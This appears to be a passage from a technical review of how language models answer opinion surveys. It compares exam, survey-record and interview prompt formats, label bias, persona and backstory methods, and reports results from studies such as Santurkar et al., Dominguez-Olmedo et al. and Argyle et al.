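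The researchers also had each model fill in whole questionnaires, with its earlier answers in the prompt. They generated 100,000 questionnaires per model, or 500 for GPT-4, and trained a classifier to tell them from real census records. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time for every model. The researchers conclude that the total variation distance between the generated and real records exceeds 0.9, but with equal numbers of each, 90% accuracy guarantees only that the distance is at least 0.8, which is still very large.

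Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern with the Pew polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used and with international opinion surveys. This changes how to read Santurkar and colleagues' finding that base models were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, and reflected the views of widowed people and those over 65 poorly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that, within each category, the groups that seemed well represented are those whose answers are nearest to an even split, while the widowed and the over-65s are furthest from one. The earlier study also found that the base model ada was the closest of its nine models to all five ideological groups, from "very conservative" to "very liberal", which is hard to explain by a political outlook.

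### How label bias can imitate a genre effect

Suppose a model has no view on the gap between rich and poor. In the exam, its letter probabilities are 0.55, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, as in the bottom row of the table above. In an interview transcript, each letter gets 0.25. Agreement is 75% in the exam and 50% in the interview, and the total variation distance between them is 0.30. A researcher who tested only this order of the options could wrongly conclude that the exam made the model much more egalitarian. Averaging over all orders removes the difference, because every option then has a probability of 0.25 in both documents.

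The experiment with the letter "I" suggests this could easily happen. If a letter gains probability because it is also a likely first word, its advantage should depend on the text before it. A reply in an interview may well begin with "A" or "I" as an ordinary word, but this is less likely after "Answer:" in an exam. A correction calculated in one genre may therefore be wrong for another, and researchers should shuffle the options separately in each.

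Reversing the options needs fewer runs than trying every order, but it corrects only part of the bias. In the exam example, averaging the two directions gives 0.325, 0.175, 0.175 and 0.325. Agreement is now correctly 50%, but strong views seem more likely than mild ones. Rotating the list through four orders, so that each option takes each place once, gives every option 0.25. However, rotation produces scales such as "disagree, strongly disagree, strongly agree, agree", which would look odd in a real questionnaire and make the document less typical of its genre. Santurkar and colleagues kept the pollsters' order in their main analysis to preserve the scale, and checked separately that their results held when they changed the order.

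After shuffling, a model can split evenly on average either because it always answers "A" or because it gives every option equal probability in every order. A model with equal probabilities shows no preference, but one that always answers "A" may have a preference that its choice of letters does not reveal. The small models in the census experiment were closer to always answering "A", while the larger base models often came near an even split before any shuffling. A near-even split before shuffling still does not rule out a preference that another method would detect, since some newer base models do track human opinion when they write freely in an interview transcript.

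*Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models act on their own moral judgments, labels the options with neutral letters and randomizes their order on every run.

Shuffling does not remove every artefact of format. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested three Llama 2 base models and six post-trained models on 2,578 pairs of lettered survey questions, sampling 50 answers to each version. Some pairs differed in ways that sway people, such as the order of the options, and others in ways that don't, such as misspelled words. All nine models changed their answers significantly when words were misspelled. The chat versions of Llama 2 tended to react less than the base versions to the changes that sway people, and more to the misspellings. A difference between answers in an exam and in another genre therefore needs to be larger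 than the difference misspellings cause before it can be attributed to genre.

### Eight other ways to ask

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their experiments with eight other styles of prompt, using only the models whose weights are public:

| Kind of change | Styles | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Survey context | 3 | Opened with a line naming the American Community Survey (two styles) or asking for an answer as if from a US household (one style) |
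| Second person | 1 | Asked about "your sex" instead of "this person's sex" |
| Instructions | 2 | Asked the reader to choose one listed option, with or without an example of the format |
| Chat | 1 | Laid the question out as a human's turn, followed by an assistant's turn that had already begun to state a choice |
| Interview | 1 | Put the question after "Interviewer:" and ended with "Me:" |

The paper reports results very consistent with its main findings. The models also answered a set of election survey questions in sequence, in an interview format, and a classifier distinguished their answers from real ones at least 99% of the time.

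These results count against any simple claim that a base model has opinions that show up in an interview but not in an exam. If a model's answers are split nearly evenly in every type of document, it has no measured position for the genre to change. The second-person questions come close to asking who the implied author is. If genre makes some authors more likely than others, a model that predicts a particular kind of author should have favoured some ages or incomes. Either these models predicted no particular kind of author, or they could not express one through letters.

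The researchers used the eight prompt styles to test whether their main pattern held, not to estimate genre effects, and most of the styles hardly change the genre. The first six keep the exam layout and add a line or reword the question. Only the chat and interview styles replace "Answer:", and each is a single template.

Their main measure could also miss a genre effect, because entropy changes very little near an even split. Suppose that, after shuffling, a model gives the four options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" probabilities of 0.32, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.18 in one genre, and the same figures in reverse in another. Normalised entropy is 0.98 in both genres, close to the value of 1 for an even split, but agreement is 59% in the first and 41% in the second. A researcher would have to compare the adjusted distributions option by option to find this difference.

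### Different prompts for questions with right answers

An older experiment gives clearer evidence that changing the frame can change a base model's answers. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They tested several models and tried six prompts on the largest, the 175-billion-parameter base model GPT-3. It wrote its answers in full sentences, so label bias did not affect them. The researchers graded the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them.

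| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theorist's answers | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |
| Trivia questions and answers (the standard prompt) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Question alone | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| Chat between two users | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Careful professor's answers | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

The standard prompt has six trivia questions with answers. The professor prompt adds a paragraph before them, explaining that a Professor Smith was told to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. This paragraph raised the share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%.

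Most of that rise came from the model giving more noncommittal answers, such as "I have no comment", which Lin and colleagues counted as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. An opinion study that measures only the probabilities of four letters could easily miss such a change.

The conspiracy prompt provides a better test of the implied author. It has the same question-and-answer layout as the trivia prompt, and GPT-3 gave definite answers about equally often under both. True and informative answers fell from 18.2% to 10.9%, or from about 149 questions to 89. When asked about the effects of aspartame, for example, GPT-3 included cancer, diabetes and autism in its list. Still, the three sample answers in this prompt name supposed enemies of humanity and recommend crystals, so they supply the author's beliefs directly, whereas a genre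 heading alone would give the model much less information about them.

The standard trivia prompt also looks worse than it should, because the researchers chose 437 of the 817 questions by testing drafts on this same model and prompt and dropping those it consistently answered correctly. On the other 380 questions, the average truth score (from 0 to 1) was 0.284 with the trivia prompt and 0.595 with the professor prompt. The gap was smaller than on the full set, where the scores were 0.209 and 0.586, but still large.

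### Exam and instruction data in newer base models

GPT-3 and the other base models in these older studies learned mostly from ordinary documents. Developers now often add questions and answers written for training, which can change what a base model predicts after "Answer:". In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe a growing set of practices that use knowledge of the tests during training. Newer models seem to get better MMLU scores from the same amount of computation, but when Dominguez-Olmedo et al. adjusted for these practices by training every model on the task before testing it, old and new models followed the same trend. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) adapts this method for cases without suitable training data.

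Answering with a letter seems to be a separate skill. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that a model in training could complete sentences with facts after 70,000 steps, but could answer multiple-choice questions drawing on the same facts only after 99,000. It became competent at verification tasks much later, at a late stage of training on long documents. A base model may therefore be able to continue a text in line with an opinion before it can pick the matching letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer a similar explanation for small models' strong bias toward the letter A in the census experiment.

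*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes this sort of training data in detail. The developers pretrained the base model on about 6 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other documents, and kept structured task data for later stages. The next stage, called midtraining, used 100 billion tokens, of which about 13.9% were synthetic questions and answers and 6.1% were instruction data. Together these made up only about 0.3% of all the text up to that point, but they came near the end, when models memorise most strongly, according to research the paper cites.

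The largest set of questions in Olmo 3's training data began as Reddit threads. The developers took posts and comments from academically relevant sections of the site and had GPT-4o mini, a post-trained chat model, rewrite them as multiple-choice questions in seven formats. This turned some forum discussions into something like an exam, with one answer marked correct for each question, and produced 5.9 billion tokens of midtraining data. In a smaller trial, a model trained on an equal mix of web text and these questions scored 58.8 on MMLU, compared with 55.6 for one trained on web text alone.

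The midtraining data also included 1.1 billion tokens from a collection of instructions and replies originally made for post-training. The developers removed the chat template and separated the messages with blank lines because, in trials that kept the template's markers, the base model wrote them in its answers and its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0. As a result, Olmo 3's base model has learned from many documents in which an assistant's reply follows a request after a blank line, with nothing to show who is speaking.

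For a model like this, an opinion question in an exam layout could come from a school paper, a synthetic quiz or a conversation with an assistant. The letter after "Answer:" may then reflect what an assistant would choose, even without post-training. The Olmo 3 developers measured knowledge and skills, so their results don't show whether midtraining changes opinions. A direct test would give the model the same opinion items, with shuffled options, just before and just after midtraining, in both an exam and a survey record. If the midtraining data made an assistant the likely author of exam answers in particular, the answers should change more in the exam than in the survey record.

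## Survey records and completed questionnaires

An opinion question seems to fit a survey record better than an exam, because its answer comes from a respondent rather than an answer key. But survey questions appear in several kinds of document, and a respondent fills in the answer in only one of them.

### Four documents that look like a survey

The statement "Vaccines are safe" appeared in the 2022 General Social Survey (GSS), a large survey of US households, with five answer options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The table shows this statement in four invented layouts. The codes and percentages are real and come from *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026), which reports them for a sample of 340 respondents.

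| Document | Text that the model receives | Likely next words | Who supplies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank form | Q7. Vaccines are safe. / 1 Strongly agree / (options 2 to 4) / 5 Strongly disagree | Q8 and another statement | The designer of the questionnaire |
| Completed record | RESPONDENT 0417 / (Q1 to Q6, with answers) / Q7. Vaccines are safe. / (the same five options) / Response: | 1 | The respondent |
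| Codebook | VAXSAFE: Vaccines are safe. / 1 = Strongly agree / 2 = | Agree | The staff who documented the data |
| Table of results | Vaccines are safe (340 respondents) / Strongly agree 36% / Agree | 34% | An analyst |

A codebook explains what each number in a data file stands for. Its answer slot has a correct answer, as an exam question does, so the probabilities there measure the model's knowledge of the coding scheme.

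The probabilities also mean different things in a record and in a table of results. If a model gives "1" a probability of 0.36 in the record, it predicts that 36% of such respondents strongly agree. In the table, the model is estimating one published figure, and its probabilities for "34%", "35%" and so on express uncertainty about that figure. Numeric labels make the two easy to confuse, because some tokenisers split numbers into single digits. A "3" could then be the start of "34%", but a researcher reading label probabilities would count it as the middle option, "neither agree nor disagree".

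A blank form has no respondent, so the last option is naturally followed by another question. Blank questionnaires and reports of results are probably much more common on the web than individual records with the full question wording, because survey organisations usually release responses as files of codes. This would explain why the small Qwen model in the QSTN guide wrote about percentages after a list of options. Even when the prompt ends with "Answer:", a model can give substantial probability to tokens other than the option letters. Santurkar and colleagues found that the option letters typically received at least 30% of the probability on average, and notably more in post-trained models.

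### How earlier answers narrow the respondent

Earlier answers show that the document is a completed record and give information about the respondent. In Huang and Lee's sample, 53.1% of Democrats strongly agreed that vaccines are safe, and 70.0% had a great deal of confidence in the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. Among Republicans, the figures were 22.5% and 18.3%. Suppose that a record is equally likely to belong to a Democrat or a Republican, and that party is the only link between the two answers.

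| What the record already shows | Probability of a Democrat | Probability of "a great deal of confidence" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| "Strongly agree" that vaccines are safe | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Party: Democrat | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The 0.70 in the middle row is 0.531 / (0.531 + 0.225), and the 0.55 beside it is 0.70 × 0.700 + 0.30 × 0.183. One opinion shifts the weights in the author formula, and a party label determines them. A long record fits few kinds of respondent, so the answer after it describes people like that respondent. To measure a whole population's position, the researcher must repeat the item after many people's records and average the results.

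*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) trains a language model on this principle. The model predicts each answer from the person's background and preceding answers, with the questions in random order. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of a whole questionnaire, here with three answers:

p(a₁, a₂, a₃) = p(a₁) × p(a₂ | a₁) × p(a₃ | a₁, a₂)

Other recent work puts part of a record inside instructions. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), each prompt is a user's message to a chat model and includes up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers. The prompt in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) contains the sentence "You are a resident of Baltimore", followed by a real resident's profile and answers from 2025. Such a text resembles a chatbot prompt more than a survey file, so a base model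 would probably continue it with the chatbot's reply.

### Three ways to describe a group in 2023

Santurkar and colleagues compared three ways of telling a model which group to answer for. They used 500 contentious poll questions, 22 US groups and the same nine models as before, four of them base models. For Democrats, the text before the question was one of these:

| Method | Text before the question | What it resembles |
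|---|---|---|
| QA | A question about party with lettered options, then "Answer: B" for Democrat | A record with one earlier answer |
| BIO | A request for a short description, then "In politics today, I consider myself a Democrat." | A form with a written self-description |
| PORTRAY | An instruction to answer "as if in politics today, you considered yourself a Democrat" | A role-play exercise |

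The implied author in the QA and BIO texts is a Democrat. In the PORTRAY text it is someone imitating one, who may exaggerate.

Most models moved somewhat closer to the groups' real opinions, but still matched some groups better than others. The study does not rank the three methods, because for each question it kept whichever text gave the best match. Choosing the best text after seeing the results also makes steering look more effective than it would with any single text.

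Part of the improvement may also be unrelated to the groups. In a separate check on the same 500 questions, Santurkar and colleagues added a sentence that named no group and asked the reader to choose one of the listed options. This raised the base model davinci's match with the US population from 0.793 to 0.844, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding an example of the format as well raised it to 0.852. The QA text also contains such an example, a question followed by a letter.

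Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues later scored the three texts separately in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025). The models are probably base models, because their names in the results table lack the "chat" or "instruct" that usually marks a post-trained version. The scores are Wasserstein distances from the real answers of 22 groups, averaged across the groups, and lower is better.

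| Text | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier survey answer (QA) | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| Short biography (BIO) | 0.193 | 0.183 | 0.162 | 0.143 |
| Instruction (PORTRAY) | 0.195 | 0.207 | 0.158 | 0.209 |
| Even split, for comparison | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 |

The earlier survey answer came closest in all four models, and again on 133 GSS questions. Llama-3-70B did worse than an even split when given an instruction to portray someone, which would make sense for a base model that processes instructions like any other text. Mistral-7B, however, did slightly better with the instruction than with the biography.

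These differences are fairly small. With its best text, Llama-2-7B barely improved on an even split, whereas training on real survey results brought all four models to about 0.10. The earlier answer may also have worked best because it showed the models how to reply with a letter, rather than because it identified the respondent more convincingly. A control could test this by keeping the same layout but making the earlier question irrelevant, such as one about the respondent's favourite season.

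Researchers have kept using these formats. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) used the QA and BIO texts as baselines, with five traits in random order. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) listed nine common types of persona prompt.

### Sixty answers before the question

Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, used a much longer record in a method they call questionnaire modelling. The 192 respondents were politicians elected to the Swiss parliament in 2023 who had answered a questionnaire for a voting advice website. Each prompt gave one politician's "yes" or "no" to 60 policy questions and ended with one of seven broader statements, such as that the state should redistribute income and wealth. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" with the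 politician's real answer, leaving out neutral answers.

| Model | Average probability of "yes" | Standard deviation | Predictions of "yes" and "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 57.8% | 23.3 | 790 and 432 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 55.2% | 9.0 | 860 and 362 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, post-trained | 50.4% | 41.0 | 651 and 571 |
| OLMo 7B, base | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0 and 1,222 |

OLMo's base model predicted "no" for every politician and every statement. This is hardly a political position, since it rejects both redistribution and the idea that everyone benefits from a free market. It looks like label bias towards a word instead of a letter, and it did not persist when the researchers shortened the record. (The paper's bias scores for OLMo need caution. A bias score is the predicted share of "yes" minus the real share. For a statement that 88.9% of the politicians accepted, the lowest possible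 score is −88.9 points, but the paper gives −94.5.)

The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model had the opposite problem. Even when given 60 of each politician's answers, it gave most politicians a probability of "yes" not far from 55%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. It predicted 54.5% of answers correctly, below the 61.6% from always choosing the more common answer to each statement. The post-trained version separated the politicians much more sharply and predicted 83.9% of answers correctly.

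That average hides a striking pattern in the base model's results:

| Statement | Correct predictions | Always choosing the more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| The state should redistribute income and wealth | 82.0% | 52.3% |
| Environmental protection is necessary even if it limits growth | 77.4% | 52.0% |
| The innocent have nothing to fear from state security measures | 26.5% | 54.6% |
| Punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them | 24.1% | 51.1% |

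Giving everyone the same answer would be right about half the time on each of these statements, so a score near 25% means that the model used the record but predicted the wrong answer for most politicians. It may have picked up how often each politician says "yes". More than half of the 60 questions propose something the left tends to favour, such as a minimum wage, so left-wing politicians probably say "yes" more often. A model that continued this pattern would predict "yes" from left-wing politicians on all four statements, which would usually be right for redistribution and the environment and wrong for security and punishment. The smaller Llama base model shows the same pattern of scores.

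If this explanation is right, the record showed that the respondent often says "yes" but not what their politics are. Rewording half of the 60 questions so that "yes" and "no" swap political sides would test it.

Adding the 60 answers did make the base models measurable. Without them, "yes" and "no" were usually not among a base model's ten most likely next tokens. With them, the results were also fairly stable. Haller and colleagues tried 50 paraphrases of each statement and calculated how much the bias score varied, in percentage points:

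| Base model | Real answers in the record | Random answers in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.9 | 3.6 |

Random answers produced nearly as much stability as real ones, so the stability seems to come mainly from showing the model what an answer looks like. Stability is a poor guide to quality here, since OLMo is the most stable model only because it almost always outputs "no". The content of the record still affected the bias scores. For the larger Llama base model, replacing real answers with random ones reversed the direction of the bias on the environment. The last answer before the statement had a particularly strong influence. Researchers could average out this effect by varying the order of the questions.

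However, the prompts were formatted as chats rather than survey records, with each question in a user's turn and each answer in an assistant's turn, even for the base models. The implied author was an assistant giving one-word replies, in a format that ordinary documents rarely contain. This may have put the base models at a disadvantage. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that base models are a very strong baseline at adapting to examples in a prompt, while instruction-tuned models struggle. Running the same 60 answers as a plain-text record would show how much of the gap between 54.5% and 83.9% comes from the format. The respondents were also politicians, who often follow a party line, so 60 of their answers should make the next one easier to predict than 60 answers from an ordinary voter would.

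### Formal records and casual prompts

Huang and Lee's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a survey record's style, because it presented the same facts about each person in two styles. It tested three post-trained chat models, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and no base model. The models received the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of each of the 340 GSS respondents. They then predicted how that person had answered two questions, one on whether vaccines are safe and one on confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety.

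In the casual prompt, the researchers asked the model to imagine being interviewed and described the person in sentences beginning "You are" or "You have". In the formal prompt, they introduced a public health survey, listed the facts as labelled fields and asked for the number of the respondent's answer. In both styles, they also varied whether party came first, in the middle or last.

They measured agreement with individuals by weighted kappa, which penalises large misses more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They measured the fit of the overall distribution by Wasserstein distance. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if it swaps the answers of two people who disagree, it gets both people wrong without changing the overall distribution.

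Agreement rose in 23 of 24 comparisons between prompts, although only seven of the increases remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The distributions were less predictable. These are the changes from the casual to the formal prompt on confidence in federal oversight, with party last:

| Model | Change in agreement (higher is better) | Change in distance (lower is better) |
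|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.06 | −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.08 | +0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.04 | −0.09 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the formal prompt improved agreement with individuals but moved the overall distribution further from the real one. The change in distance was small, but it remained significant after correction when the researchers averaged over the three positions of party. In eight of the 23 increases in agreement, the average squared error also grew, and kappa rose because the model spread its predictions more widely.

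Because the formal prompt had changed the layout, tone and grammatical person at once, Huang and Lee ran a follow-up that combined each layout with each wording. On the confidence question, the labelled list raised agreement by 0.10 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the formal wording changed it by only +0.02 and −0.01. However, the formal wording moved Claude's predicted distribution 0.14 further from the real answers on this question, while the list moved it 0.09 closer.

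Huang and Lee suggest that the list helps because it makes party more prominent. Putting party first in the casual prompt raised agreement by 0.16 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.12 for Claude, which fits this explanation. If they are right, the list could help without the models inferring a different kind of document or author.

The result may not carry over to base models. A chat model replies as an assistant to either version, but for a base model a list of labelled fields is one of the clearest signs of a survey file. The list could therefore change the implied author as well as make the respondent's party easier to find. Testing a base model on the same four combinations of layout and wording, but with facts irrelevant to the question, would help to separate these effects. A more prominent party label could not then explain any effect of the list.

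## Interview transcripts

An interview transcript records an answer in the words someone used to another person, whereas a survey record reduces it to a code. The way the interviewer talks also suggests who is being interviewed.

### The parts of a transcript

A transcript template needs a label for each speaker. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) puts "Me" before the answer, while Binz and colleagues use "Interviewee" and Grief-Albert and colleagues use "PARTICIPANT". The interview-style prompt that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried on census questions also ended in "Me". "Participant" is a researcher's word, so it makes the transcript likely to be from a study. "Me" suggests a person writing up their own conversation, perhaps for a blog or as a joke. None of these studies compared labels, though the experiment would be easy to run.

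The interviewer's wording also affects what kind of person the model writes as. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, which had base models write life stories, kept its opening question simple because complex or academic language drew replies from more educated characters.

Earlier turns in an interview transcript serve the same purpose as earlier answers in a survey record. Grief-Albert and colleagues used one earlier turn, in which the participant says "I am a Democrat", while Argyle and colleagues used up to eleven.

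Finally, the researcher must decide where the answer ends. After finishing the participant's reply, a base model will often write the interviewer's next question and answer that too. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) found that base models also swapped the speakers' roles and added stray text, such as computer code and a website credit for a hurdy-gurdy sound. They used a second language model to reject such replies, along with any that contradicted the person's earlier answers. Post-trained models can also write both sides of the conversation, as GPT-3.5 sometimes did when playing a patient in a research interview in *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023).

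Argyle and colleagues avoided this by taking only five tokens, which is enough for "strong Republican" but too few for "Well, I used to vote Republican, but". A strict limit therefore favours people who answer briefly. Grief-Albert and colleagues let the model keep generating and told their classifier to use the first part of the text if it looked like an answer.

### Who gets interviewed

People reach different kinds of interview by different routes, so "interview" covers several genres.

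| Document | How people come to be in it | What they expect to happen to their words |
|---|---|---|
| Research interview | A researcher recruits them because they fit the study | Publication in extracts, without their name |
| Press interview | A journalist thinks readers will want to hear from them | Publication soon, under their name |
| Oral history | An archive seeks people with a link to a place, a job or an event, often late in life | Preservation for strangers, usually under their name |

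Each type of interview gives different weights to possible speakers in the author formula. When the topic is the gap between rich and poor, the speaker in a press interview is likely to be a politician, executive or campaigner, and many of them have a prepared line. An oral history gives more weight to older people talking about their own lives. The speaker in a research interview is probably closest to an ordinary member of the public, but confidentiality keeps most full transcripts off the web. A base model has therefore probably learned far more from press interviews than from research interviews, and a bare "Interviewer:" may suggest a magazine profile even when the researcher had a survey in mind.

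None of the experiments below compares these three kinds, but some borrow from real interview projects. Kang and colleagues took their questions from the American Voices Project, which designed them for collecting oral histories. Using existing oral histories directly is harder because, as *Anthology* reports, too few are public to match the respondents of a large survey.

### The GPT-3 interviews of 2022

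Argyle and colleagues ran the best-known early test of the interview format, using the base model GPT-3. They took twelve questions from the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, on subjects such as race, church attendance, party and vote. For each of 4,270 respondents, they wrote an interview containing that person's real answers to all but one of the questions. The remaining question came last, and GPT-3 answered it. They repeated this for each question, which produced more than 50,000 prompts.

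The interviewer read out the options, so GPT-3 could answer "somewhat interested" instead of giving a letter. The researchers counted an answer only if it exactly matched an option. For every question, at least three quarters of the answers met this standard, but the final analysis included only the 1,782 people with complete, valid data from both the survey and GPT-3.

The test compared how strongly pairs of answers were associated in the real survey and in GPT-3's output, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The average difference between the human and GPT-3 values was only −0.026, but larger differences in opposite directions partly cancel in this average. Among real respondents, churchgoing was associated with ideology at 0.28, compared with 0.12 when GPT-3 supplied the ideology. Churchgoing had almost no association with discussing politics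 among real respondents (0.01), but GPT-3 produced an association of 0.14.

These results show that a base model uses the earlier turns, but not what the interview format contributed, because the researchers asked these questions only in that format. In a separate study of voting, they used a different genre, a first-person self-description ending in "In 2016, I voted for". GPT-3's choice between the two main candidates matched the respondent's for 97% of strong partisans and 62% of independents. Much of its success therefore depended on the description stating a party.

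### Life stories before the survey

The *Anthology* method replaces a short list of traits with a life story, and it has four steps.

1. A base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, answers an open question that begins "Tell me about yourself". The researchers collected about 10,000 of these backstories.
2. They estimate each narrator's demographics. GPT-4o, a post-trained model, picks out any age, income or education that the story states. For everything else, a Llama 3 model continues the story with an answer to a demographic question, 40 times, and the answers give a probability for each category.
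3. They match stories to real survey respondents. The score for a match is the product of the story's probabilities for that respondent's traits. If a story has a probability of 0.7 of coming from a woman and 0.5 of coming from someone over 65, its score for a woman over 65 is 0.35.
4. The model receives the story, followed by the respondent's demographic traits and the survey questions. Each answer stays in the text when the next question comes.

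Matching can be one-to-one, which maximises the total score, or "greedy", which gives each respondent the best-matching story even if another respondent already has it.

The researchers compared this with Santurkar and colleagues' short QA and BIO texts, which list a respondent's traits. They used 6 to 8 questions from each of three Pew surveys, on food and medicine (Wave 34), politics (Wave 92) and artificial intelligence (Wave 99). The figures are average Wasserstein distances from the real answers, for base models and greedy matching:

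| Model | Text before the survey | Wave 34 | Wave 92 | Wave 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | BIO | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | QA | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3 70B | Backstory | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | BIO | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | QA | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Backstory | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| (Two random halves of the real respondents) | | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

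Backstories improved Llama's results on all three surveys, by 3% to 10% over the better short text. For Mixtral, the short biography was closer on two of the three. The paper's headline figures are improvements of up to 18% in distance and 27% in consistency, but it gives the same two percentages for the difference between greedy and random matching. They therefore seem to measure the benefit of choosing the right story rather than the benefit of using a story instead of a short text.

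With random matching, where a random story is followed by the correct traits, the distance on Wave 34 was 0.270 for Llama and 0.274 for Mixtral. Both results are worse than those with the short biography, so a story about the wrong sort of person can evidently be worse than no story.

A later study found a larger benefit. For *Anamnesis*, a web platform that runs such simulations, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) repeated the three surveys with Llama 3.1 8B, probably the base version. They used stories that base models had written in reply to a series of interview questions. The distances were 0.147, 0.218 and 0.139, well below those for either short text on every survey. The stories were not the only difference between the studies, however, since the distance for the QA text alone on Wave 34 was 0.235, compared with 0.432 with Llama 3 8B in *Anthology*.

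The longer interviews come from Kang and colleagues, who tested five base models on what supporters of the US parties think of each other. One measure was the gap between how a party's supporters and its opponents rate it. For the Democratic Party, the human gap was 1.63 points on the rating scale. The models' gap was 0.05 to 0.69 points with the QA text and 0.70 to 1.26 with the interviews, so even with the interviews, the simulated partisans' ratings differed less than those of real partisans.

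They also varied the interview, using Mistral Small and a different survey about the parties. Going from one question to ten lengthened the average interview from 598 to 2,107 words and brought the model's answers closer to the human ones. Rejecting faulty replies reduced the distance between them by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

Length and consistency clearly help, but neither is unique to interviews. Testing the effect of genre would require comparing the same life told as an interview and as an essay of equal length, and none of these studies made that comparison.

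### Acting out opinions and estimating them

Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that research on simulated opinion has confused two tasks. In *emulation*, the model answers as one person at a time and the researcher counts the answers. In *estimation*, the model states the percentages directly. For the item about rich and poor, emulation means collecting 100 replies and finding that 40 agree, while estimation means asking what share agrees and reading "40%". Someone who follows the polls could estimate well without being able to give believable answers as 100 different voters.

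The study tested three base models and their post-trained counterparts on 59 four-option questions about economic inequality from a September 2019 Pew survey. The seven conditions were no particular group, Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, upper-income people, and Protestants. The table gives the average error across the seven conditions (lower is better).

| Model | Emulation, total variation | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, total variation | Estimation, Wasserstein |
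|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, post-trained | – | – | 0.142 | 0.267 |
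| Even split, for comparison | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

The base models were better at emulation in every condition. The post-trained models were usually better at estimation, though the 7B pair was about level. The base models' emulation beat an even split in only 11 of 21 comparisons when measured by total variation, but in 20 when measured by Wasserstein distance. They often missed the exact option but put the probability near it.

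The researchers then tested whether the simulated groups differed from each other as real groups do. For each of the 15 possible pairs of the six groups, they measured the distance between the two groups' answers, once for people and once for the model. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the 15 distances had the same order for the model as for people. The size ratio compares how large the distances are, and a ratio of 1 would mean that they were as large for the model as for people.

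| Models | Rank correlation, base | Rank correlation, post-trained | Size ratio, base | Size ratio, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 2.06 |

The base models shrank group differences to about 70% of their human size, and the post-trained models roughly doubled them. This large contrast appears in all three model pairs. The rank correlations are weaker evidence because they are almost equal for the 32B model pair, and because the 15 group pairs are not independent, since each group appears in five of them.

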